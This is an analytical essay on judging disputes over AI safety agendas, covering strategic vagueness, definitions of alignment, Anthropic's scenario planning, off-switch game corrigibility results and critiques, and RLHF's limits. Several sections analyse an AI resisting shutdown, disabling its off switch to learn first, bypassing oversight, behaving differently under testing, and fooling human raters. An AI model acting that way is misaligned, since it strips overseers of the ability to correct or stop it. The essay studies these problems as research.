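Sometimes an ally replies to a critic by defending an improved version of the claim. In a political example from *Don't Feed The Trolls*, the Republican politician Eric Cantor falsely denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that tax rates fell overall under Reagan, and accused the interviewer of dishonesty. The interviewer had answered what Cantor actually said, and seemed unfair only to someone who had the blogger's better version in mind. Anyone who builds a stronger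 version of an agenda ("steelmanning") should therefore say that the version is new.

A critic makes the same retreat as the leader by writing that monitoring is useless, saying under pressure that it is only insufficient, and later calling it useless again.

### Why vagueness can pay

Often the record contains no clear claim to check. Suppose the group had written only that monitoring "will be central to keeping advanced AI safe". A funder may take this to mean that the method will work, a recruit that the job will be important, a regulator that developers have the danger under control, and other researchers only that most safety plans will include a monitor. All of them can support the group, and its members can tell any critic that they meant something else.

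The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued in 1984 that organizations often benefit from such ambiguity, contrary to the usual advice to be clear. It lets people who disagree unite behind the same words, and it lets an organization change direction without contradicting itself. It also amplifies what people already think of a speaker, so those who trust a group tend to interpret its ambiguous statements favourably. *They are always ambiguous when they don't know* (2023) adds that ambiguous statements are easier to deny.

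Scientific institutions face the same temptation. *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change* applies Eisenberg's theory to a major science-funding agency in New Zealand and argues that communication staff may use ambiguity to manage competing demands and to encourage creative responses. The second purpose is respectable, since a broad goal lets researchers try approaches that a precise one would rule out. But Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) also describe a less favourable view, that ambiguity makes collective action difficult and is hard to repair because nobody knows what to fix.

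This research explains why vagueness persists, but it doesn't show that any particular group is vague on purpose. A group may be vague because its members disagree or don't know what their method will achieve. Either way, its claims are harder for outsiders to evaluate, because a vague prediction loses little support when it fails. A critic can reduce this difficulty by writing down the two or three things a vague sentence might mean, objecting to each separately, and asking the group which it meant.

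### The senses of "alignment"

The word "alignment" can cause the same confusion. People disagree about whether it covers a model's goals or only its behaviour, and about whether an aligned AI has to succeed.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, defined alignment narrowly in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). Under his definition, an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an AI that buys apples because it wrongly believes the person prefers them to oranges is still aligned. An aligned AI can also overlook a terrible side effect or build an unaligned AI by mistake.

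*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) goes further by requiring an agent to understand its user's intentions and robustly achieve them, so the one that bought apples would fail. Companies often use "alignment" more broadly still. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), research on "alignment capabilities" includes any new training method that makes a model more helpful, honest and harmless, such as by removing bias. But the same post uses "the technical alignment problem" for the danger that a system more competent than human experts will pursue goals that conflict with people's interests.

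Christiano has also defined AI alignment broadly, as building systems that "robustly advance human interests", in *AI alignment topics*, an undated document about research funding. The record doesn't support accusing Christiano of moving between a grand definition for attracting researchers and a modest one for answering critics. In the 2018 post, Christiano said that the definition given there was narrower than others, called a broader one defensible, admitted that the new one was "extremely imprecise", and described having used the term differently before. By 2021, in an AXRP podcast interview, Christiano was using the more specific term "intent alignment", which makes the confusion less likely.

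A critic can still dispute the narrow definition on other grounds. Christiano preferred it partly because the problems it leaves out, such as working out what people really want, seemed much less urgent to him. Anyone who thinks an AI could do great harm through well-meant mistakes will reject that judgement, and may worry that readers who adopt the definition will pick up the judgement too.

Christiano also worried about broad usage of the term "alignment". In a passage that Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, quotes and agrees with, Christiano warned that companies were using alignment to train very cautious, inoffensive systems. People annoyed by those systems might come to think that alignment means making AI inoffensive, and turn against the whole field.

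A retreat happens when somebody proves a claim in one sense of a word and takes credit for it in another, not whenever different people use the word differently. Shackel tested Michel Foucault's statements about truth for this by replacing each "truth" with Foucault's own definition, and the exciting statements became mundane. Suppose a company announces that its new model is its "best aligned" yet, because the model misbehaved less often in tests. If "aligned" means "misbehaves less often in our tests", the statement is true and useful. If it means "trying to do what people want", the tests are only indirect evidence, because a model that detected it was being tested could get the same score.

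### A plan for every scenario

Anthropic's *Core views* raises a different problem, because its plan seems to fit whatever happens. It describes three scenarios and a response to each. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient to align advanced AI, and Anthropic would spread the benefits of AI. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility but a large scientific effort can prevent it, and Anthropic would develop safe training methods. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one, and Anthropic would gather evidence and raise the alarm.

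It is hard to name a result that would contradict this plan. A safety technique that works counts as progress, and repeated failures count as evidence for the pessimistic scenario, which the plan also covers. Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and that a model that passes even very hard tests could exist in either kind of scenario. It expressed "little attachment" to its research plans, which it regarded as short-term bets.

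The defence is that Anthropic was choosing what to do under uncertainty, not predicting one outcome. A doctor who suspects three illnesses may order tests for all of them, and no result would show that ordering them was a mistake. In 2023 there was little evidence about how hard alignment would be, so planning for only one possibility would have been worse. Anthropic was also open about this uncertainty, so a critic who accused it of hiding a confident prediction would be attacking a strawman.

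But a portfolio makes sense only if its parts can coexist. An investor can hold shares and bonds at once, but a company can't both build the most capable models and refrain from building them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that building them for safety research raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 percentage point in the optimistic scenario and by 10 in the intermediate one, but lowers it by 15 in the pessimistic one by bringing dangerous systems closer. If the scenarios are equally likely, building the models lowers the overall chance by about 1.3 points. If their probabilities are 30%, 50% and 20%, it raises the chance by 2.3 points. The list of scenarios therefore can't justify the policy without estimates of each one's probability and of the harm the policy would do in it, and Anthropic published neither.

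Anthropic acknowledged the trade-off and gave separate reasons for working with large models, including that some safety methods work only on them and that the most serious problems might not appear in smaller ones. Critics can test those reasons. A defender who answers these critics by saying that nobody knows how hard alignment is would be using evidence for the modest claim to support the bold one.

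Other parts of *Core views* are specific enough to check. Anthropic suggested that the computing power used to train the largest models might grow about a thousandfold in five years. It promised to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if they met safety standards. It also thought that rewarding a model for following a sound process, rather than for its results, might be the most promising route to safe systems of roughly human ability. Critics can ask whether Anthropic still thinks this and, if not, what changed its mind. Its estimate that human-level AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving within a decade is much harder to fault, because it allows for a nearly 90% chance that it won't arrive.

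A later essay, Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, keeps a similarly wide range of possible difficulty. Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, says the problem could be as hard as building a steam engine, running the Apollo moon programme or solving P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. He argues that researchers haven't seen much evidence to rule out the Apollo level. The essay therefore shows no sign of a retreat, but it also supports the complaint that results so far have done little to distinguish between these scenarios.

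Anthropic's statements about individual models are easier to contradict than the three scenarios, because critics can object to the statements more precisely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) claims that the company found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, only limited misalignment in particular contexts. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluation group METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in another part of the report, on the risks of automating research. One reason was that a survey about how people used the model was weak evidence of the overall risk.

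In April, Anthropic released its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview and revised it three days later. In the revision, Anthropic states that certain passages about risk cover only failures like those found in that model, not all future alignment risks, and that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole of it. Anthropic called these changes clarifications, but dated them and listed them at the front of the document. A critic who had objected to the broader wording on April 8 could use that list to show that the objection was not a strawman.

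## Whether corrigibility critiques of assistance games hit the real proposal

Researchers on assistance games have argued that a machine unsure of what a person wants will let that person switch it off. Critics, several of them connected with MIRI, have replied that it often won't. The proposal is better documented than most disputed agendas, because its central claim is a theorem published with its assumptions. But Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, has described the result in talks in stronger terms than the paper used. A critic could therefore refute one version without refuting the other.

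### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Alignment researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the goal could give a machine a reason to behave this way.

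In their game, a robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know how good the action would be.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who knows which case is real, the human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6. The robot defers because the human's decision contains information the robot lacks.

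Call the action's value to the human U, and write E for the average over the robot's beliefs. Then

value of deferring to a rational human = E[max(U, 0)]

value of the best alternative = max(E[U], 0)

According to the theorem, a robot facing a rational human never does worse by deferring, and does strictly better if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Even a very confident robot defers, though it gains less by doing so.

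The proof assumes that the human knows the action's value and always decides accordingly. The game also lasts one round, asking carries no penalty, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relaxed the first assumption in the same paper. They considered a human who sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake, and found that the robot stops deferring if it is too confident or the human is too unreliable. So they did not claim that an uncertain robot always defers. They thought it was sometimes right not to, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, later worked out what the robot does for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that its choice depends on only five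 statistics.

### What the proponents said it proved

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew fairly modest conclusions. They wrote that uncertain machines have an incentive to accept human oversight and are "a promising area for research". They did expect the main insight to hold in more complicated situations but left the effects of errors in the robot's model to future work.

Russell made bolder claims in later talks. The conference slides of Russell (2017) listed a proof that people are better off with the robot as a "desired theorem", and proposed moving the theory gradually towards reality. The slides of Russell (2019) stated as theorems, beneath a diagram of the off-switch game, that the robot has a positive incentive to let people switch it off and that it is "provably beneficial". In slides for another lecture, Russell presented deferring, asking permission and allowing a shutdown as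 features of the optimal solutions to an assistance game.

Slides are weaker evidence than a paper because a speaker may mention the conditions aloud. But "theorem" is a strong claim, and a critic who attacks "provably beneficial" is attacking a phrase Russell used.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell was more cautious in a June 2021 interview on AXRP, calling assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool. Hadfield-Menell said that building present AI systems as solutions to assistance games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own, because the available methods could not track uncertainty well enough. The 2016 paper had been cautious too, so this was not a retreat. The proponents described the same result with different degrees of confidence, and a critic has to say whose description they are criticizing.

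### Carey's games

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey, then an assistant research fellow at MIRI, considered errors in the AI's model. He described a game in which an AI chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. The human knows which value is correct and tells the AI what to do.

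There is a 90% chance that the AI has the right reward function, in which case it learns from the order and obeys. In the other 10% of games, a programmer has made a sign error, and the AI values the risky action at 2 or 54 instead of 2 or −50. Both numbers are higher than 1, so the faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human says. In half of these cases, or 5% of all games, the human loses 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5 per game. The human can't gain more than 2 in any game, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does.

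Carey then let the human order a shutdown after the AI had started on the risky path. The expected value stayed negative, because the faulty AI had no reason to obey that order either. Under the off-switch theorem, an AI has a positive incentive to allow shutdown only if it thinks its action might be bad, and this AI was sure its action was good.

Carey got a better result by hard-coding the AI to obey a shutdown order. The human can now order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A working AI takes the safe action, which is worth 1, and a faulty one starts on the risky path and shuts down, which is worth 0, so the expected value is 0.9. But if a faulty AI can find a path that avoids the shutdown button, it will take that path, and the human again expects to lose.

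Carey tried to repair this by changing the AI's rewards. A large reward for shutting down makes the AI shut down even when it is working properly, so it achieves nothing. Giving the AI exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing works if avoiding the button has even a slight disadvantage for it. This fails if avoiding the button brings the AI a small benefit, for example because it can use the button's parts for something else.

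These games show that the failure is possible, but the size of the loss depends on Carey's invented numbers. If the chance of error were below about 6%, the first game would have a positive expected value even without a shutdown option, though the faulty AI would still disobey.

Carey granted that the theorem applies if the designers make no errors in the reward function or the prior (the AI's initial beliefs about what people want), but objected that people need an off switch mainly when designers have made errors. Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that would work even if much of the rest of the system was wrong. Carey thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system as an assistance game.

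This was a fair critique of the published claim. Carey stated the theorem correctly and investigated a problem that its proponents had explicitly left open. The critique showed that "provably beneficial" needs a large condition attached, though it did not refute the paper. Russell's 2019 slides used the phrase two years after Carey's critique.

MIRI described Carey's results less carefully than Carey did. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Carey's work, describes four scenarios in which CIRL violates the four conditions for corrigibility. One condition is that an AI should have no incentive to press its own shutdown button. Carey's AI violates it only after the designers add a large reward for shutting down, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never proposed. Carey writes in the summary that the failures occur when the reward function is wrong and "typical patches are applied".

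Russell's own group had also raised the problem. Carey adapted the framework of *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-authored. The paper showed that a robot can serve a fallible human better than by obeying blindly if it works out what the human really wants, but only if it sometimes disobeys. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human. This is an advantage if the robot's model is right.

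If the robot's model of human preferences omits something people care about, the robot obeys less than it should. Suppose a travel assistant considers only price and speed, and its owner orders a slower, more expensive train because it is quiet. The order makes no sense under any preferences the assistant can model, so it books a different train. Milli and colleagues warned that a wrong model could have "disastrous effects" and advised designers to err on the side of obedience. Accusing the whole group of ignoring such errors would therefore be a strawman.

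### Fully updated deference

MIRI's best-known objection concerns what happens once the AI has learned all it can. Arbital's undated page *Problem of fully updated deference* presents the argument, starting with an AI that thinks one of three goals is the right one, each with equal probability. The AI starts to pursue the first goal, sees its programmers reaching for the off switch, and concludes that the first goal was wrong, which leaves two goals with a probability of one half each.

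Suppose an AI is unsure which of several goals is right, and expects a compromise between them to be worth 40 by the standard of the right one. People know the right goal and, though less capable, would achieve 60 on their own. The AI therefore prefers to shut down. So far this is the argument for assistance games.

But the AI could also prevent the shutdown, watch people until it learns which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself, which might be worth nearly 100. It would still value what people know, but it could get that knowledge without obeying them. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain about the goal.

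Arbital considers making the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal by watching people. This fails because the AI has a reason to defer to people only if their actions depend on which goal is right, and in that case it can learn about the goal by watching them.

The argument does not show that the AI ends up with bad goals. If the AI learns what people really want, its resistance to correction does no harm. According to Arbital, someone who could specify initial beliefs that reliably led to this outcome would have reduced the whole alignment problem to building an AI with those beliefs. But if the AI learns something else, it resists correction just as an AI with the wrong fixed goal would, and nobody at the time knew how to rule that out.

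The original paper already made the central point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that it was an "important limitation" that the human's decision was the robot's only source of information. With other sources, they wrote, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide. The earlier example, with an action worth +10 or −20, shows why the robot might do this.

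| The robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a human who is never wrong | 6 |
| Defer to a human who is wrong 10% of the time | 4.6 |
| Disable the switch, learn the action's value, then decide | 6 |

If the human never errs and the robot can learn everything, the robot is indifferent between deferring and disabling the switch. If there is any chance of human error, it prefers to disable the switch. MIRI's argument therefore shows how much the theorem depends on one of its assumptions, as the paper had acknowledged, but does not refute the theorem.

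On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Hadfield-Menell what happens when the AI has learned all it can from human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell answered that people's preferences might keep changing, which would leave the AI something to learn. But if designers had set up the learning correctly and it had removed the uncertainty, he said, "you do actually not need an off switch". He admitted that the assumptions about these agents were "quite unclear", and thought it was probably a mistake to build systems that become fully rational in the long run. He therefore accepts MIRI's conditional claim but doubts that anyone should build the kind of machine it applies to.

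### Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022

In October 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander explained the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* and published comments by Russell and Yudkowsky. Alexander imagined an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It cares what people want only when it comes to the colour, so once they have said red, it has no further use for them.

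Russell replied that the argument "simply seems to misunderstand the CHAI proposal". He wrote that the AI in the example is certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its designers had given it a prior that gave zero probability to everything except people wanting paperclips in one of three colours. A sensible prior would be broad, and an AI that started with one would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

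Yudkowsky answered that the AI can stop learning before it is certain. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts, or when such evidence isn't worth gathering. It then acts on its best guess, and because it can predict that it will reach this point, it will defend itself beforehand.

Russell is right that Alexander's example assumes an absurd prior, but the argument works without one. Suppose an AI thinks it equally likely that Alice prefers cheap hotels and that she prefers quiet ones. Alice prefers quiet ones, but her employer limits what she can spend, and the AI's model leaves out employers. On that model, each cheap booking is three times as likely if she prefers cheap hotels. After five cheap bookings, the probability the AI gives to the truth falls from 50% to about 0.4%. Russell could correctly reply that a good prior would include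 employers, but that brings back Carey's objection that the AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter.

More observation may not fix such an error. In the AXRP interview, Filan asked whether an AI could tell a human who is behaving irrationally from one who cares about something the AI's model omits. Hadfield-Menell said that in at least some cases it couldn't, because the same behaviour fits both explanations.

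Russell also defended the theorem directly, arguing that the AI prefers to announce whatever action it has in mind and let people switch the AI off. If it is already certain what they will decide, it is indifferent. He asked what the problem is if the action is to keep observing and this is guaranteed to be harmless.

The exception for certainty matters more than Russell acknowledged. An AI that plans to stay switched on, learn what people want and then do it will judge that a rational person would approve. It is therefore indifferent about asking, and if it thinks people might refuse by mistake, it prefers not to ask. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' terms, a robot certain of an action's value defers only if the human is perfectly rational.

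Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed less than it seemed on another point. Alexander had objected that assistance games only move the difficulty, since someone must still specify how the AI should infer preferences. Russell compared this to dismissing a square-root algorithm because the root isn't written into it. Yudkowsky agreed that learning preferences is progress towards an AI that people would never need to stop, but thought it wouldn't help build one that they could stop.

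Alexander thought the crux was whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. That seems right, but more precisely, the two sides disagree about how far from human values a learner that people know how to build would end up. Both can accept that a well-designed learner ends up with the right values and that a badly designed one won't obey the off switch. Russell argued that an AI whose goal differed from the true one by 0.1% could still give people at least 99.9% of what they wanted. Yudkowsky expected any rule that anyone could state to produce a goal so far off that maximizing it would destroy everything people value. Neither gave evidence about how large the error would be, and a theorem about the off-switch game can't provide it.

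MIRI's objection therefore applies to a claim Russell did make, that uncertainty makes an AI safe to switch off. It applies to the 2016 paper only where that paper had already admitted a limit. When challenged, Russell defended the strong claim rather than retreating to the paper's modest conclusion, on the condition that the prior was good enough. The difficulty lies in meeting that condition.

### Results since then

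Russell's own group has since weakened the theorem further. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which Garber, Subramani, Russell and colleagues presented in 2025, drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows.

In one example, an AI has written code to delete some files. The human's computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and the code is either an old or a new type. All four combinations are equally likely. The human knows only which operating system the computer runs, and the AI knows only which type of code it wrote.

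| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The AI bypasses a perfectly rational human because it knows something the human doesn't.

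Giving the human more information can make the AI ask less often. In a variant with three system versions, the AI always asks when the human knows only the first digit of the version number. When the human knows the full number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the AI asks about only one of its two types of code.

Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff in the game may not capture everything people care about, so an AI that avoids oversight only when doing so raises that payoff could still do harm. They also prove that the AI can always defer in optimal play if it knows nothing useful that the human doesn't, which preserves the original result in a narrower form. But the description of optimal solutions in Russell's lecture slides is false as a claim about assistance games in general. Garber and colleagues cite Arbital's page among the reasons to study games with several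 rounds, so work from Russell's group now treats the problem as a subject for research.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth disputes two other assumptions. He considers an assistant that is 90% sure Alice would like an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. But the assistant might mishear Alice's answer, or she might be deceiving herself. If the chance that her answer doesn't reflect what she wants exceeds about 1.2%, the assistant does better by not asking.

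Neth's argument partly repeats what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found about humans who make mistakes. Neth's abstract describes the off-switch game as one in which AI agents "always defer", which fits the theorem but not the rest of the Hadfield-Menell paper. Neth's more useful point is that the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right reward function, but whether the assistant asks now depends on its prior, which is presumably just as hard to specify.

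Neth also questions whether an AI will choose to learn at all. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, but the proof only covers agents that maximize expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may refuse information because it could be misleading. One could answer that designers should avoid building such agents, but Neth replies that many people weigh risks this way and may want an AI that decides for them to do the same. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic AI should doubt that it will always update correctly.

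Neth concludes that proponents of "provably beneficial" AI face a dilemma. Strong assumptions yield interesting guarantees that may not apply to real machines, while weak assumptions apply widely but prove little. This is a good objection to Russell's phrase, but it does little to weaken Hadfield-Menell's view of assistance games as a tool for analysis, since part of the tool's purpose is to find out which assumptions a guarantee needs.

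Garber and colleagues credit a 2022 post by Freedman and Gleave with relaxing the assumptions that asking is free and that the game lasts one round. In Neth's example with a perfectly reliable Alice, asking gains only 0.5, so an assistant that thought the interruption was worth −1 to her would book without asking. In a game of many rounds, a robot that obeys a shutdown order loses every later chance to be useful, so if Alice switches it off to reject its first idea, it may prefer to stay on and suggest another. Giving her a separate "wait" button would remove that reason to stay on, because switching the robot off would then mean that she had no use for its other ideas either.

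The more recent *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) relies less on uncertainty. It replaces the single reward with five separate ones, for deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. Their weights are so far apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in one round of the partially observable game, and extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, allowing for error in each learned part. A sign error like the one in Carey's game should then do less harm if it affects only the task reward, though the same error in the deference reward could still make the agent resist correction.

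## Whether RLHF was ever offered as a full solution

Critics of RLHF argue that it can't make advanced AI safe, and its developers answer that they never said it would. In the dispute over assistance games, both sides could quote a published theorem. The dispute over RLHF has nothing comparable, so finding out who is right requires reading scattered papers, company posts and forum comments in order of date.

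The two sides often mean different things by "RLHF". It can mean training a model on human judgements, made with or without help from AI systems. Some critics are really objecting to companies that release models trained this way and call them "aligned". More recently, people have also used the term loosely for everything companies do to make models behave well.

### How RLHF works

People can often recognize good behaviour without being able to define it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this ability to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network called the reward model learned to predict their choices, while the robot learned by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model. They kept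 comparing clips of the robot's latest attempts throughout training, which took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the language model (the "policy") to write answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained by imitation.

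If r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A, the model predicts people's choices with this formula:

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

The scores therefore measure what people prefer, which may differ from what is good. Suppose a model writes two summaries of a report, one that is accurate and one that reads better but contains an error. Raters who notice the error choose the accurate summary, and the rest choose the flawed one. If 80% notice, the accurate summary scores 1.39 points higher. If the report is difficult and only 30% notice, the flawed summary scores 0.85 points higher, and collecting more comparisons would only make that wrong score more precise.

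Policy training then exaggerates the mistake. Suppose the model initially writes each summary half the time. The policy that best balances the scores against the penalty multiplies the odds of the flawed summary by exp(0.85 ÷ w), where w is the weight of the penalty. The model then writes the flawed summary 70% of the time when w is 1, 84% when w is 0.5, and more than 99.9% when w is 0.1, even though three raters in ten would have caught the error.

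OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early, simple case of human raters being fooled. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. They could do that because they knew what the raters were missing, but on harder tasks nobody may know. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) cites a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

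More feedback does fix some failures. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reported that when human feedback stopped early, a system playing the video game Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth for ever instead of trying to win. The reward model was extrapolating to situations that nobody had judged, and more judgements would have corrected it.

### What its developers wrote

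"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) made modest claims. Christiano and colleagues noted the concern that an AI's objectives might not match people's values, and wrote that successfully communicating people's objectives to an AI would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns". They concluded that training on human judgements now took little enough human time to be practical with modern systems. OpenAI's announcement likewise called the removal of hand-written goals one step towards safe AI. DeepMind's made a larger claim, describing a crucial step towards AI that works "with and for all of humanity". None of the three set out the remaining steps, so readers in 2017 could not tell from them how far the developers expected the method to go.

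In its August 2022 alignment plan, OpenAI wrote that it did not expect RLHF "to be sufficient to align AGI", because RLHF depends on people accurately evaluating what a model does, and a more capable model might learn to tell them what they want to hear. But it called RLHF a "core building block" for the proposals it was most excited about, such as debate and amplification, which use AI to help people judge AI. OpenAI published the plan three months before it released ChatGPT and before any of the critiques below, so this position can't have been a retreat in response to them.

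The plan was bolder in relying on AI to do alignment research, because OpenAI thought it could probably align such systems well enough without fundamentally new ideas. A critic may well dispute that, but has to show that people would misjudge the systems even with AI assistance, because OpenAI had already conceded that they would without it.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, explained in a forum comment why people worried about safety had worked on RLHF. They preferred human feedback to fully automated rewards, such as points for winning games, and wanted to move the culture of AI companies towards it. They needed it to work before they could test more ambitious methods, and they wanted a realistic baseline to compare those methods with. Cotra added that many of them, including Christiano, agreed that human feedback alone would probably lead to an AI takeover.

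In his first-hand account, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), Christiano says that since 2015 he had expected simple versions of RLHF to run into difficulties and perhaps prove "totally unworkable". People may be unable to judge the consequences of an AI's actions, and an AI could behave well until it had a chance to do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to took no interest in these deeper problems because they thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more boring reasons. Christiano hoped that a working version would motivate people to fix the deeper problems.

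A recollection published after the criticism had begun is weak evidence of what someone thought in 2017. But this one matches OpenAI's plan of the previous summer and the agenda that Leike and others published in 2018, which already proposed using trained models to help people evaluate later ones. On this record, none of RLHF's main developers offered training on unaided human judgement as a full solution, so a critic who says they did is attacking a strawman.

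Christiano claimed more for RLHF than that it was a first step. He thought that better feedback, some of it from AI, and training on inputs chosen to make the model misbehave would give people "a good chance of aligning modestly superhuman AI". He also listed what critics would have to show to change his mind. Most of their arguments concerned AI above human level, and they had not shown how far above it the problems would start. He thought their case that a model would learn to deceive its trainers despite simple countermeasures could justify a probability of 50%, but not 90%. They also had not shown that nobody could fundamentally improve RLHF. A critique that proves only that unaided raters make mistakes doesn't address any of these cruxes.

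The developers' disclaimers also don't answer a complaint about researchers' priorities, because researchers can agree that a method is insufficient and still spend too much time on it. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* objects that many alignment researchers work on techniques that might succeed now but will predictably fail for superhuman systems, and says OpenAI's scalable alignment team has about seven people.

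### People who hoped for more

Some people did expect more of RLHF. In late 2022, a forum user asked whether it solved outer alignment, the problem of giving a model a training signal that rewards what people really want. (Inner alignment is the separate problem of whether the model ends up pursuing what the signal rewards.) The user made an exception for tasks that people can't judge, but thought RLHF solved 80% of outer alignment and couldn't understand why researchers were so divided over it. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, from January 2023, says that even junior alignment researchers, including its author, had taken RLHF for a "not-too-bad-solution" to outer alignment.

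One critic replied to the forum question that reinforcement learning had been the classic example of why outer alignment is hard, and that RLHF only put a person in charge of the reward button. A defender answered that training can optimize a model further for RLHF's rewards than for earlier hand-written ones before the results go wrong, and called this progress even if it fell far short of what advanced AI would need.

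The critic also said that in practice RLHF meant hiring online workers to think about each task for a few seconds. Another participant pointed out that the raters for WebGPT, OpenAI's web-searching model, had received a 17-page manual and spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison. The critic apologized and changed seconds to minutes, but still thought that such raters would be no match for much more capable systems. The other participant largely agreed, and was hoping for AI assistance for that reason.

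Critics may answer enthusiasts like the questioner, who were the weakest defenders of RLHF, but they shouldn't attribute those enthusiasts' hopes to RLHF's developers. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike jokingly called one extreme approach the "RLHF YOLO story", in which developers collect a lot of feedback "and then hope for the best".

### Splitting the question

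In December 2022 Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, complained that people arguing about RLHF were switching between different questions. His *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022) addresses them separately. The main questions and his answers are below.

| Question | Shlegeris's answer |
|---|---|
| Is training a powerful AI on the judgements of unaided people a promising plan? | No. It amounts to hardly trying, and would probably go badly |
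| Will a good plan include training on some overseer's judgements? | Very likely, as one component |
| If researchers improve RLHF, will they have a solid plan? | "Surely not" |
| Does such training select for models that merely look aligned? | Yes, but he knows of no compelling alternative |
| Were the first papers worth writing? | Somewhat, because the technique will be more mature when AGI arrives |
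| Has RLHF done great harm by making AI easier to sell? | Unsure, though it may well have sped up AGI |

The first two answers are compatible if "RLHF" means something different in each. Shlegeris uses it for training on any overseer's evaluations, including those of people helped by AI and other software, though he briefly wonders whether that usage is unreasonable. He thinks RLHF is no more an alignment plan than backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a neural network, because developers will use both whatever their plan is.

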